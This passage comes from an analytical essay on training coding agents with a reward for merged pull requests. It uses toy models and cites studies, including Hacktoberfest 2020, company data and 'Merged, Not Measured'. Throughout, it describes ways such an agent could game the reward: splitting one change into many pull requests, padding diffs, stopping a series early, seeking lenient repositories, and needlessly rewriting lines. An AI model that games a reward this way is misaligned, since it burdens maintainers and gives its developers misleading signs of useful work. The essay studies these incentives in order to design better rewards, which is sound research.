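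Meanwhile, splitting the change makes the user less likely to get all of it. However the agent divides the 400 lines, the length penalties multiply to exp(−0.4) = 0.67, so the chance that all n pieces are merged is 0.67 × 0.9ⁿ. Each extra piece reduces that chance by a tenth of its value.

That last row depends heavily on the assumption that maintainers decide on each piece independently, though the expected number of merges does not. If maintainers always merged all four pieces or none, the whole four-piece job would be merged 81 percent of the time, more often than the single pull request. Even with independent decisions, if the agent can revise and resubmit each rejected piece once, with the same chance as before, the whole job is merged 84 percent of the time in one piece, 87 percent in four and 83 percent in ten. A moderate split can therefore be good for the user as well as for the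 agent's reward.

How much the agent gains depends on what exactly the developer rewards:

- With a penalty of 1 for each closure, the expected reward rises from 0.21 for one piece to 7.29 for ten, so the penalty makes splitting relatively more attractive.
- If a whole run scores 1 as soon as a maintainer merges any of its pull requests, two halves of 200 lines raise the expected score from 0.60 to 0.93. The chance that both halves land is only 0.54.
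- Paying per merged line nearly removes the gain from splitting. Even 400 one-line pull requests would earn only about 360 lines, compared with 241 for one piece. But now the agent gains from padding. Stretching the single pull request to 1,000 lines raises the expected reward to 331, although its chance of a merge drops to 33 percent.
- Paying only when the whole issue is complete makes the bottom row of the table the reward, so one piece is best, or a few pieces if the agent can resubmit. (Such a reward has loopholes of its own.)

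An agent that may open only one pull request per task can't get extra reward by splitting a change. That limit is becoming less common. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026) announces built-in support for stacks, which are chains of pull requests that each build on the one below. Coding agents such as Copilot can create them.

### When is splitting good practice?

Reviewers have asked for smaller changes for decades, so a long series of short pull requests isn't suspicious in itself. *Small CLs*, part of Google's public engineering guidance, says a changelist (CL), Google's equivalent of a pull request, should usually be one self-contained change. About 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large, but 200 lines would also be too much if spread across 50 files. The guidance allows reviewers to reject a change for its size alone.

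Harold argues in *In Praise of Small Pull Requests* that in a change to 40 files, a reviewer could easily miss one condition with true and false swapped. The mistake would be much more obvious if that condition and its test were the whole change.

Google defines a small change by its focus and warns against simply counting lines. Its guidance says that tests belong with the code they test, even though they make the diff longer, and that larger refactorings should be separate from bug fixes. When several changes depend on each other, the system must keep working after each one. An agent that moved its tests into a second pull request to collect another merge would break the rule about tests, even though each diff would be shorter than the combined one.

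Three questions separate this kind of splitting from the artificial kind:

1. Does each piece stand alone, so that a reviewer can judge it and the project still works if nothing else follows?
2. Does the series finish the job?
3. Does the total effort of reviewing it fall, for the same amount of care?

The time-zone repair in the web shop could pass all three. One pull request would add the shared module with its tests, and three more would switch the checkout, the invoices and the emails over to it. If the agent stopped after the checkout because that was easiest to get merged, each piece would still stand alone, but the series would fail the second question. A merge reward encourages the agent to stop early because it has already been rewarded for the merged pieces.

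The third question is the hardest to answer. Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes to get oriented in each pull request and then reads 20 lines a minute (both figures are invented). The 400-line job takes 25 minutes to review in one piece, 40 minutes in four and 70 in ten. Splitting then saves effort only if it speeds up the reading, avoids a round of corrections, or lets people review just the parts they know. GitHub's tutorial *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* mainly illustrates the last of these. It divides a 1,721-line product search into a data catalogue, a search interface, the connection to a chat assistant and the display, so that a data specialist needn't read the display code. However, it includes no review times.

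The number of pull requests is a poor guide to whether the work is useful. In a forum thread, *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a contributor to the programming language Mojo lists 11 pull requests, made over 16 months, that replaced the language's hashing system. The project had accepted a written proposal first, and the contributor tried to keep changes to the public interface small at each step. The contributor also notes that an agent could now push someone to the top of the project's contributor leaderboard with "tons of small PRs" of little value. Counting merges would give both series similar rewards.

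Automating the test would be difficult. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026), which gives agents a finished change and asks them to organise it into separate commits, notes that the task has no single correct answer. Adjacent lines may serve different purposes, and one logical change may be spread over many files. Most benchmarks for coding agents check only whether the final code is correct.

### Do small diffs still matter when agents write the code?

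Rootly, which makes software for managing outages, required small pull requests for two years, then dropped the rule. *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* explains that agents tend to produce a whole feature at once, from database to display. When the company asked them for stacks of small pull requests, the results were correct but took more effort to review. The pieces didn't stand alone. Comments on the second pull request often depended on decisions in the fourth, so reviewers still had to understand the whole feature, now across five browser tabs.

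Rootly now labels each pull request by how much damage a mistake could do. A 3,000-line feature can count as low risk if it sits behind a feature flag (a switch that keeps new code off until someone turns it on), doesn't change the database structure and goes to the company's own staff first. A 12-line change to the index of a table with 50 million rows is high risk. These examples are convincing, and they fit the earlier finding that maintainers hesitate over tiny changes to JSON templates. But the post gives no figures for outages or missed bugs before and after Rootly introduced the labels, and the approach depends on being able to turn features off quickly.

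InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* reports that Rewind, a backup provider, has adopted the same risk-based model. Patrick Debois, a founding figure of the DevOps movement, goes further and questions whether a team with shared goals needs pull requests at all once agents work this fast, though he still sees a use for them in open source, where contributors have to earn trust.

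The argument for small diffs is that people review large ones poorly, and agents haven't changed that. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a post about two similar projects at the software company Lunar Logic, cites a study by SmartBear and Cisco in which reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded about 200 lines. The post predicts that teams will abandon small batches as inconvenient, then relearn their value after enough bugs. Some developers already impose limits. According to InfoQ (2026), Joe Buza tells agents to keep each pull request in a stack under 200 lines and to make sure it can "make sense on its own".

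*The software industry* (apenwarr.ca, 2026), by the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, takes a position in between. The author built a spending-limit feature of about 12,000 lines whose three parts kept changing one another, so nobody could have written them in a tidy order. The author divided it into three pull requests afterwards, and the team preferred those to twenty-four small ones. For Tailscale's mature core product, the author favours small steps. The post also describes something very close to artificial splitting, in which an agent easily cuts a change into a dozen pieces that satisfy a size rule and leaves reviewers with a dozen tedious reviews.

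Much of this disagreement goes away if size and risk are used for different purposes. Potential damage is the better guide to how carefully someone should check a change, while size and focus affect how well anyone can check it. Switching to risk labels wouldn't remove the incentive to split, either. Even at a company that readily merges 3,000-line changes, and so has a small length penalty, an agent rewarded per merge would still earn more from ten pull requests than from one.

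### Pull requests are getting larger

If agents were already splitting their work on a large scale, pull requests should be shrinking. They are growing. The table compares median sizes at the more than 400 companies in DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), at a business software company studied by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, and in the two Lunar Logic projects:

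| Source | Comparison | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX | July 2025 and June 2026 | 44 lines | 72 lines |
| He and colleagues | Early 2025 and April 2026 | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* | Project with little AI and project with Claude writing the code | 66 lines | 210 lines |

Very small changes have also become rarer, falling at Lunar Logic from one pull request in five to one in twenty. In LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*, the 75th percentile of pull request size was 157 lines for work without AI, about 290 for agents' pull requests and over 400 for those that people wrote with AI help. Jellyfish's *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* reports a smaller increase in size, of 18 percent.

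Agents also often bundle work. According to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), nearly 40 percent of agents' pull requests combined several tasks, and excessive size was among the three most common reasons for rejection. But agents' pull requests may not be growing much, since Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found only minor changes in their scope from quarter to quarter. Part of the overall growth in pull request size may come from agents writing a larger share of the code.

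None of this contradicts the predicted bias, because the prediction compares an agent trained on merges with the same agent trained some other way, whereas the trend reflects differences between today's agents and people. For example, a merge reward could cut an agent's typical pull request from 150 lines to 90, and the median across all pull requests would still rise as that agent replaced people who typically wrote 40.

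Longer code can also hide splitting. If a person would solve a problem in 60 lines and an agent needs 400, the agent could split its version into four pull requests of 100 lines each. Each one would still be longer than the person's single pull request.

### A company that made merged pull requests its target

The closest thing to a real test of splitting is a study by He and colleagues of people working with agents. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company in the study told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Merged pull requests per engineer eventually rose to 2.3 times their earlier level.

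If developers had split their changes, pull requests would have become smaller, but the share with 10 lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent. For a typical developer at April 2026 levels of AI use, the researchers estimate from their model that the number of pull requests rose to about 1.8 times its earlier level and the number of lines changed to about 2.2 times. The extra work wasn't mainly routine. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold, while maintenance grew 1.9-fold, close to the overall rate. Output also rose as each developer adopted AI and hardly changed when the target was announced, which is when gaming should have begun.

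This is good evidence that the company didn't reach its target just by splitting changes. Some splitting is still possible, because a developer whose agent writes three times as many lines could split every change in two and still submit larger ones. He and colleagues acknowledge that more verbose code may explain part of the growth and that they couldn't measure how much the added lines accomplish. The number of pull requests also matters to reviewers, whatever the reason for it, and the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

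### Hacktoberfest 2020

Hacktoberfest is an annual event in which the cloud company DigitalOcean encourages people to contribute to open-source projects. In 2020, the company offered a T-shirt or a planted tree for four valid pull requests in October, and planned for 70,000 shirts (DigitalOcean, *Announcing Hacktoberfest 2020*, 2020). At first, pull requests counted even if no maintainer accepted them, and the projects hadn't agreed to take part.

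A YouTube video then showed how to earn the shirt with almost no effort, and thousands of people copied it, according to *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, which is based on an interview with the event's leader, Phoebe Quincy. Many added a useless comment to a line of code or put wrong punctuation into documentation. Pal (2020), in *Hacktoberfest Spam*, describes receiving a change from "this book" to "the book" from someone who had sent similar edits to several other projects. Another participant tried to add the heading "Great Work" to the introductory page of the HTML Standard, as domenic.me (2020) shows in a screenshot.

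DigitalOcean says the amount of poor work between September 30 and October 3 exceeded anything it or GitHub had seen. It changed the rules on October 3, while the event was under way. From then on, a pull request counted only if a maintainer had labelled it as accepted, or if the project had opted in and a maintainer had merged, approved or labelled it. In effect, DigitalOcean replaced a reward for submitting with a reward for acceptance. About 2,000 projects had opted in by October 3 and about 63,000 by the end of the month.

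The event's final figures give only a rough idea of the effect. In 2020, DigitalOcean counted 621,104 pull requests, of which 172,599 went to projects that weren't taking part and so earned nothing. Maintainers labelled only 9,598, or 1.5 percent, as spam or invalid. That surely understates the number of worthless edits, since labelling takes effort and another 114,944 pull requests had already qualified under the old rules. In 2021, participants made 294,451 accepted contributions. That is 23 percent fewer than in 2020 if the pull requests that qualified under the old rules are included, and 9 percent more if they aren't. Maintainers reported better quality in 2021, but DigitalOcean published no measure of it.

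DigitalOcean's later switch from a free shirt to digital rewards had a clearer effect. Participation fell well below that of earlier years. In *hacktoberfest-data*, Cowley, who built the system that runs the event, attributes the fall mostly to the missing shirt. Cowley also noticed that many people stopped after one accepted pull request but few stopped at two or three, apparently because they wanted to reach the target of four.

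Hacktoberfest is strong evidence that rewarding people for the number of pull requests they submit can attract worthless ones, but it is weaker evidence about splitting. The reported abuse consisted of trivial, unneeded edits, not useful changes split into several. The engineers in the company study also had a reason to raise their count, but their colleagues reviewed their work and would have noticed many small fragments. An agent that submits changes to strangers' projects is more like the Hacktoberfest participants, except that a merge reward depends on someone accepting the change.

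Quincy recalls that some participants got around even that requirement by setting up fake repositories and approving their friends' pull requests. DigitalOcean began excluding repositories that existed to hand out easy contributions. In the year without the shirt, Cowley found that these repositories accounted for far more pull requests than spam did.

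## Would it favour lenient repositories?

The easiest way to get a change accepted is to send it to a repository that accepts almost everything, which is why the fake repositories of Hacktoberfest worked. A coding agent rewarded for merges would gain from doing the same if it could choose where to submit. Few agents have that choice today, and the best-documented surges of agent-written pull requests in 2026 went to projects that rejected most of them. The more likely problem is training data that comes mostly from lenient repositories.

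A lenient repository merges a larger share of comparable changes than other repositories do, but it is hard to tell which changes are comparable. A project that merges nearly everything may not be lenient, since its owner may request only worthwhile changes.

### How much does the repository matter?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Merged, Not Measured*. Its researchers filtered 71,677 agent pull requests, had language models label 7,660 candidates and read 1,613 by hand. This left 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 repositories. Of the 1,105 fixes that were closed, 57 percent were merged.

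To see which factors went with a merge, the researchers fitted nested models, a series of regressions in which each model adds one group of factors to the model before it. They measured the fit of each with a pseudo R²:

pseudo R² = 1 − ln(L) / ln(L₀)

L is the probability the model assigns to the outcomes that occurred, and L₀ is the same probability for a model with no factors. A score of 0 means the model does no better than giving every fix the same 57 percent chance, and a score of 1 means perfect prediction.

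| Factors added | Pseudo R² after adding them |
|---|---|
| Controls, including diff size, type of inefficiency, tests, outside review and stars | 0.053 |
| The agent and the style of its description | 0.119 |
| Shape of the diff, including the share of deleted lines | 0.144 |
| Added machinery, such as a new production file | 0.145 |
| The repository's history with agents and the submitter's standing there | 0.232 |

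Each group's contribution includes only what the earlier groups left unexplained. Repository history and standing was added last and still improved the fit the most. Dropping that group from the full model lowers the score to 0.145, while dropping the agent and its description lowers it only to 0.217. Even the full model leaves most of the variation unexplained.

One factor in the last group is the share of other agent pull requests that the repository had merged before the fix arrived. The odds of a merge are 13.7 times as high when this share is 1 as when it is 0, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.3 to 30.0. For a more realistic comparison, between repositories that had merged 30 percent and 95 percent, the odds differ by a factor of 13.7^0.65, or about 5.5. That is the difference between a 33 percent chance of a merge and a 73 percent chance. This 40-point gap is larger than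 the 29 points an agent would gain by switching from performance fixes to documentation. But it is an association, and moving the same fix to a more lenient repository might not raise its chance of being merged.

Merge rates vary in a similar way with the agent's own record in the repository. Excluding fixes that were still open, maintainers merged 37 percent of fixes where the agent was new and 31 percent where it had appeared before but had nothing merged. They merged 70 percent where they had already merged at least 20 of the agent's pull requests.

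Popular projects merged fewer of the fixes, but this difference disappeared once the model included each project's earlier merge rate. An agent looking for easy approval would therefore do better to choose projects by their past merge rate than by their low star count.

Broader studies suggest the same. In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) predicted merges across all types of task, counting open pull requests as unmerged. They then scrambled one factor at a time and measured the predictions again. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, scrambling the repository's earlier activity lowered the score by 0.071, diff size by 0.049 and type of task by only 0.005. Earlier activity doesn't directly measure leniency, though, and the task labels came from keywords in titles, so they may be too crude to show much effect.

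*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same 280 repositories, leaving out those still open. Its variance estimates imply that being in a repository one standard deviation stricter than average multiplies the odds of rejection by about 3 for agents and 2 for people. Part of that difference may arise before review, since the size of agents' pull requests also varied more between repositories than the size of people's did. Better written instructions for agents in some projects seem to explain little of the variation between repositories, which changed by less than 2.5 percent after accounting for instruction files and stated policies on agents.

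### Does the change itself matter?

*Merged, Not Measured* found that most of the characteristics it coded didn't distinguish merged fixes from rejected ones. The type of inefficiency made no detectable difference. Fixes with test changes were merged 55 percent of the time, and fixes without them 58 percent.

The exception was the share of changed lines that a fix deletes. The delivery-date fix in the web shop adds 12 lines and deletes 5, so its share is 5/17, or 0.29. The typical share was 0.26 for merged fixes and 0.15 for rejected ones, and merged fixes had the higher share in 50 of the 74 repositories with both outcomes. With the other factors held fixed, each additional 10 percentage points multiplied the odds of a merge by about 1.3. The researchers' examples suggest that maintainers prefer fixes that replace code over ones that add a new cache or helper. An agent could also raise this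 share by needlessly rewriting working lines.

The coding probably missed other differences between merged and rejected fixes. The researchers showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, and asked which it would merge without revealing the outcomes. It picked the merged fix in 33 pairs. The model may have seen some of these public pull requests during training, but the result is still a good reason not to conclude that maintainers ignore the change itself.

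The researchers also ran some of the fixes to see whether they made the software faster:

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Number run | 23 | 30 |
| Why they were eligible | Reported a measurement | Changed a test and were practical to run |
| Measurements of each version | 3, on one workload | 12 at each of three workload sizes |
| Standard | At least half the claimed improvement | A significant gain of at least 5%, and any claimed figure reached |
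| Met the standard | 6 | 18 |
| Fell partly short | 4 | 3 |
| Failed | 13 | 9 |

The difference between 18 of 30 and 6 of 23 doesn't prove that maintainers recognise good fixes. As the table shows, the two groups differ in how the researchers chose them, how carefully they measured them and what counted as success. For 16 of the rejected fixes, an AI agent also had to make up the workload, which may not have matched the situation the fix was meant for.

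A merge reward would have given a score of 1 to nine merged fixes with no significant gain, including three that made the software slower. It would also have rewarded 14 fixes that changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. The sample favours small, self-contained fixes, so the share that failed may be higher than usual. The sample is also too small to show whether lenient repositories accept more of these failures than strict ones.

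### Self-merges look like leniency

A self-merge is a merge by the person who had the agent open the pull request. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually open pull requests from their user's own account, and that user often has permission to merge. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 81 percent of Codex's merged fixes were self-merges, as were 95 percent of Cursor's and 84 percent of Claude Code's. Of the 306 self-merges, 209 came within an hour, and 97 percent of those had no written comment from a person.

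A quick merge can make a project look as if it has no standards, and sometimes the check really was too light. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it. But the code never filled the new storage field, so the program still recomputed the data every time for decoded audio.

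In other cases, the user has already rejected some changes before a pull request is opened. LogicStar, which runs a public dashboard of agents' pull requests, explains that Codex opens a pull request only after a person approves, while Copilot opens drafts without asking. Suppose two developers with the same standards each ask an agent for ten changes and want four of them. The Codex user throws away five before opening a pull request and merges four of the remaining five, a merge rate of 80 percent. The Copilot user gets ten pull requests and merges four, a rate of 40 percent.

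People also merge their own work. *Merged, Not Measured* examined five repositories with many pull requests from both agents and people. Of the pull requests opened in the first half of 2025, 41 percent of those by agents and 80 percent of those by people were merged. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the figures were 39 percent for agents and 35 percent for people. Much of the apparent preference for people therefore arose because they could merge their own work without anyone else's approval.

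Permission wasn't the only factor, however. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated results in a prompt. No one approved it, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got a colleague's approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes after that.

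Having only one reviewer doesn't seem to make a project lenient either. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests. A single developer both reviewed and revised the agent's work in 78.9 percent of cases. The merge rate was 81.2 percent when one person handled a pull request and 80.3 percent when several did.

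### An agent that chooses where to submit

A project's merge rate is a poor guide for outsiders when it includes developers merging their own agents' changes. A developer who merges 95 percent of what their own agent produces may merge nothing from a stranger's agent. In *Merged, Not Measured*, maintainers merged only 3 of 48 closed fixes from accounts with no recognised association with the repository. Most of these fixes came from Copilot and Devin, whose bot accounts count as unassociated until a repository merges something from them, so insiders may have requested many of them. Even so, an agent that picked projects by merge rate alone would probably have fewer of its changes merged than the rate suggests.

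An agent trained on merges could learn to look for better signs of leniency, such as a project often accepting outsiders' first contributions. A separate baseline for each repository would give it much less reason to look. Without one, the agent would also have a reason to stay where its work had been accepted before, or to build up a record with easy edits first. But a record built on easy edits might not help much, because the link between an agent's record and later merges may partly reflect users who keep using an agent that suits their project.

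OpenClaw, an open-source autonomous agent, shows what automated submission can look like to a project's maintainers. Bathija (2026), in *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, reports that the project received two pull requests a week in December 2025 and 3,400 a week by February. The share merged fell from about 48 percent to under 9.3 percent. One contributor submitted 106 pull requests in a day, with a median gap of three seconds between them. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review and reviews OpenClaw's pull requests, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem as well as direct experience of it.

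This doesn't look like a search for lenient repositories. An agent seeking a high merge rate would have left OpenClaw for almost any other repository. An agent rewarded for each merge, with no penalty for closures, might still stay. At the 8.2 percent merge rate that Bathija gives for first-time contributors, 106 submissions would bring almost nine merges, although hasty ones would surely do worse than average. A small closure penalty would remove that incentive. With a reward of 1 per merge and a penalty of 0.1 per closure, a submission has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being merged is above 9.1 percent.

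*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had called AI slop, meaning careless machine-made work. The monthly count peaked at 342 in May 2026. Maintainers merged fewer than 1 percent of them, as the label would suggest. Most affected repositories had fewer than five such pull requests, but the worst cases reached 454 pull requests and 298 authors. That many authors suggests many people sending agents to well-known projects more than it suggests a few agents choosing their own targets.

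Some projects do expect agents to submit work unsupervised. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) quotes rules against autonomous agents from rust-analyzer, Zed and Bitcoin, among others. Starship, a tool for customising the command line, names OpenClaw in its ban. DSPy, a framework for programming language models, tells agents, "If you are an AI agent reading this: do not open PRs." These rules are evidence that maintainers worry about unsupervised submissions. They don't show where else an agent had submitted or how it picked the project, so we can't tell from them whether any agent was looking for easy merges.

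### Leniency doesn't last

A lenient project might not stay lenient for long, because maintainers respond to the extra work agents create. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all their agent pull requests without review fell from 34 percent in May 2025 to 13 percent in February 2026.

*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) lists several other projects that have restricted who may contribute. Ladybird, a web browser, now takes pull requests only from its maintainers, though its policy doesn't show that AI was the only reason. tldraw and Flue reportedly close outside pull requests automatically and redirect proposals to issues or discussions. Ghostty, a terminal program, asks contributors to link each pull request to an issue it has already accepted. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, also built Vouch,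 a system that, according to Bathija, stops people from contributing until someone vouches for them.

*You can contribute if you* (2026) identified 42 projects that ban AI use outright, 18 of them mainly to protect code quality. GitHub has also made restrictions easier to apply. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) cites GitHub's announcements of new settings for pull request access in February 2026 and of a limit on open pull requests from people without write access in June.

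These measures reduce what an agent can gain by choosing its own targets. They do little about leniency when the agent's user owns the project, since that user can merge whatever they like.

### An agent that never chooses

Suppose a company trains an agent on pull requests from two projects, with 90 percent of them from a lenient one. For each task, the agent can write a careful fix or a quick one, and it starts out doing each half the time. The merge rates are invented:

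| | Careful fix merged | Quick fix merged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict project | 60% | 30% |
| Lenient project | 95% | 95% |

The lenient project supplies 95 percent of the rewards, but careful and careless fixes earn the same there, so on average those rewards don't push the agent toward either. The strict project still rewards careful fixes more, but it provides only a tenth of the data. In the softmax model, the push toward careful fixes is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.30) = 0.015 per step, compared with 0.15 if all the data came from the strict project.

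This push toward careful fixes is so weak that a small bias in the lenient project is enough to reverse it. Suppose the lenient project's owner merges 97 percent of quick fixes and 93 percent of careful ones, because quick fixes are shorter to review. The average difference becomes 0.1 × 0.30 − 0.9 × 0.04 = −0.006, so training favours quick fixes. If the agent treats all projects alike, it will also make quick fixes in the strict project, where they are half as likely to be merged as careful ones.

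A real agent can see which repository it is working in, so it might learn to be careful in strict repositories and quick in lenient ones. That would limit the damage in strict projects but leave lenient ones with worse code. It is unclear how well a language model would keep the two habits separate.

Training the agent to imitate the company's merged fixes instead would have a related problem. At the rates in the table, 50.8 percent of those fixes would be careful, barely more than the 50 percent the agent started with. If the company used only merged fixes from the strict project, 67 percent would be careful.

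Real merges also seem to reveal more about the change in some repositories than in others. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the share of deleted lines clearly distinguished merged from rejected fixes in repositories that had previously merged between 40 and 91 percent of agent work. The researchers detected no such link in repositories that had merged less, and their estimate for those that had merged more was unstable. Agents may therefore learn the most about what maintainers want from merge rewards in projects that decide case by case.

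### How lopsided could the training data be?

A company that collected every public merge would get most of its data from small projects. The version of AIDev used in *Merged, Not Measured* contains 2.7 million agent pull requests, about 97 percent of which went to repositories with 100 stars or fewer. LogicStar finds that people seem to use Codex mainly on repositories with at most ten stars. Many of these are presumably personal projects, where the person who merges the agent's change is also the person who asked for it.

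Agent work is also concentrated among better-known projects. In the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 404 of 2,807 repositories received 83 percent of the pull requests. Xu and colleagues found that 79.4 percent of agent pull requests were open at the same time as another in the same repository. For infrastructure code, Barrak and colleagues report that the most active 1 percent of repositories account for 19 to 36 percent of pull requests, depending on the type of author. According to Help Net Security, the median repository had only one or two agent pull requests in three months, while repositories with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 because of a few very heavy users.

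When the agent that opens the most pull requests also has the highest merge rate, its share of merges is larger than its share of submissions. In Yu and colleagues' data, Codex opened 49.6 percent of the pull requests, in 1,918 of 6,673 repositories. Its share of merges, calculated from the reported merge rates, was 61 percent.

A project that receives a lot of agent work isn't necessarily lenient, however. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the programming language Mochi merged 54 percent of the 80 closed performance fixes it received from Codex, while an Android cleaning app merged 95 percent of its 41. A company's own data may also differ a lot from public GitHub, especially if many of its customers are businesses that require a colleague's approval before merging. But if strict public projects keep barring agents, a company that relies on public merges will have fewer and fewer strict decisions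 to learn from.

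## Can the reward be corrected for task difficulty?

A developer can adjust a merge reward so that easy tasks no longer yield higher rewards than hard ones, but this doesn't make the reward favor valuable work. For that, the developer needs an estimate of each task's value, which is harder to get than a merge rate.

### Four adjustments

Let R be the plain merge reward of 1 or 0, and let p be the merge rate that the developer expects for that kind of task in that repository. In the two-task example, p is 0.84 for documentation and 0.55 for the performance fix, and a merge is worth 1 unit and 30 units respectively. The developer could subtract p as a baseline, standardise the reward (subtract p, then divide by the standard deviation), divide by p, or multiply by a value weight v:

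| Reward | Documentation: merged / not merged | Performance fix: merged / not merged | Average for documentation | Average for performance fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| R − p | 0.16 / −0.84 | 0.45 / −0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| (R − p) / √(p(1 − p)) | 0.44 / −2.29 | 0.90 / −1.11 | 0 | 0 |
| R / p | 1.19 / 0 | 1.82 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v × R | 1 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 0.84 | 16.5 |

Subtracting p rewards the agent for doing better than expected. A merged documentation change earns little because it was likely to be merged anyway, and an unmerged one brings a large penalty. If the agent's merge rate equals p on both tasks, its gains and losses cancel on each, and the 0.29 advantage of documentation disappears.

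Standardising also brings both averages to zero and gives the rewards for every task the same spread. For easy work, this makes the penalty for an unmerged change larger than the reward for a merged one, so one unmerged documentation change cancels the reward from five merged ones.

Dividing by p gives every task an average reward of 1, but the reward becomes very noisy for hard tasks. Its variance is (1 − p)/p, which is 0.19 for documentation, 0.82 for the performance fix and 19 for a task that maintainers merge 5 percent of the time. To measure the average reward with a standard error of 0.1, a developer would need 19 attempts at documentation, 82 at performance fixes and 1,900 at the 5 percent task. Errors in p also matter more than they do with subtraction. If the developer estimates p at 2.5 percent for the 5 percent task, dividing by p doubles the average reward to 2, while subtracting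 p raises it from 0 to 0.025.

The value weight is the only adjustment that accounts for what the work is worth, and it doesn't need p. Suppose two performance fixes are each worth 30 units and take equally long, but one has a 55 percent chance of being merged and the other 5 percent. A sensible agent would start with the likelier one, and the value weight encourages that. If p were subtracted from the reward, the agent would have no preference between them. So correcting for difficulty removes the preference for easy work even where that preference is reasonable.

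### Skill and time

The averages in the table are for an agent of average skill. A better agent's average reward, after subtracting p, is the amount by which its merge rate exceeds p. If it exceeds p by 5 percentage points on documentation and 10 on performance fixes, its average rewards are 0.05 and 0.10. The agent therefore learns to prefer performance fixes because it is unusually good at them, and would do so just as strongly if nobody needed faster code.

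If the agent does 5 percentage points better than expected at both tasks, which task earns the higher reward depends on the adjustment. Subtracting p gives 0.05 for both. Standardising gives documentation more, at 0.14 against 0.10 for the performance fix, while dividing by p gives the performance fix slightly more, at 1.09 against 1.06.

An agent whose chance of a merge is below p loses reward on average by submitting. If submitting nothing earns 0, the agent does better by holding the work back, much as it would under a closure penalty. A developer who set p from the merge rates of stronger agents could therefore teach a weaker one to avoid the tasks it most needs to practise.

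When time is limited, the reward can still favor quick tasks. An agent with the 5-point edge receives 12 × 0.05 = 0.60 for an hour spent on 12 documentation tasks, but only 0.05 for an hour spent on one performance fix. If the reward is divided by p instead, the hourly totals are 12 and 1. Weighting by value gives the performance fix the higher hourly reward, in line with the value of the work.

Weighting rewards by value creates the opposite bias, toward long tasks, if training scores each attempt and ignores time. Suppose the fix is worth only 10 units. Its average reward is still 5.5 per attempt, against 0.84 for documentation, although an hour of documentation would produce almost twice as much value. A time penalty can correct this. At 0.1 units a minute, the average reward per attempt becomes 0.34 for documentation and −0.5 for the fix.

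### Choosing a task and learning from it

Developers normally subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise, not to change what a model prefers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) explains why it has no other effect on average. The baseline multiplies the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the model's possible next steps. Those probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0 and the baseline contributes nothing.

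Subtracting a baseline works only if the baseline doesn't depend on the step the agent takes. When a user assigns the performance fix, p is 0.55 before the agent does anything, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. If the agent picks the task instead, p depends on its choice, and subtracting it changes which task the agent learns to pick. Subtracting the same 0.7 from every reward would not change the 0.29 gap.

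The order of operations also matters for value weights. If the developer subtracts p first and then multiplies by v, both tasks still average 0, however large v is. The agent learns more from each attempt at valuable work but gets no higher average reward for choosing it. To affect the choice, the developer has to multiply the merge reward by v and then subtract a baseline that is the same for every task.

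Many language models now train with a method that builds the baseline in, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, often eight.
2. Each attempt gets a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
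4. Training makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If six of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success counts as 0.58 and each failure as −1.73. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a "prompt-local baseline", because an attempt earns credit only for beating other attempts at the same prompt. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model with a similar baseline. They took ten attempts at each of 1,024 problems, scored them with tests and used the average reward as the baseline.

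GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same prompt, so when every prompt contains one assigned task, training can't create a preference between easy and hard tasks. But if the prompt tells the agent to pick an issue from a list, and half the attempts go to documentation and half to performance fixes, all of them are compared with the same average reward of 0.695. Documentation attempts then score on average 0.145 above it and performance attempts 0.145 below, so training again favors easy work.

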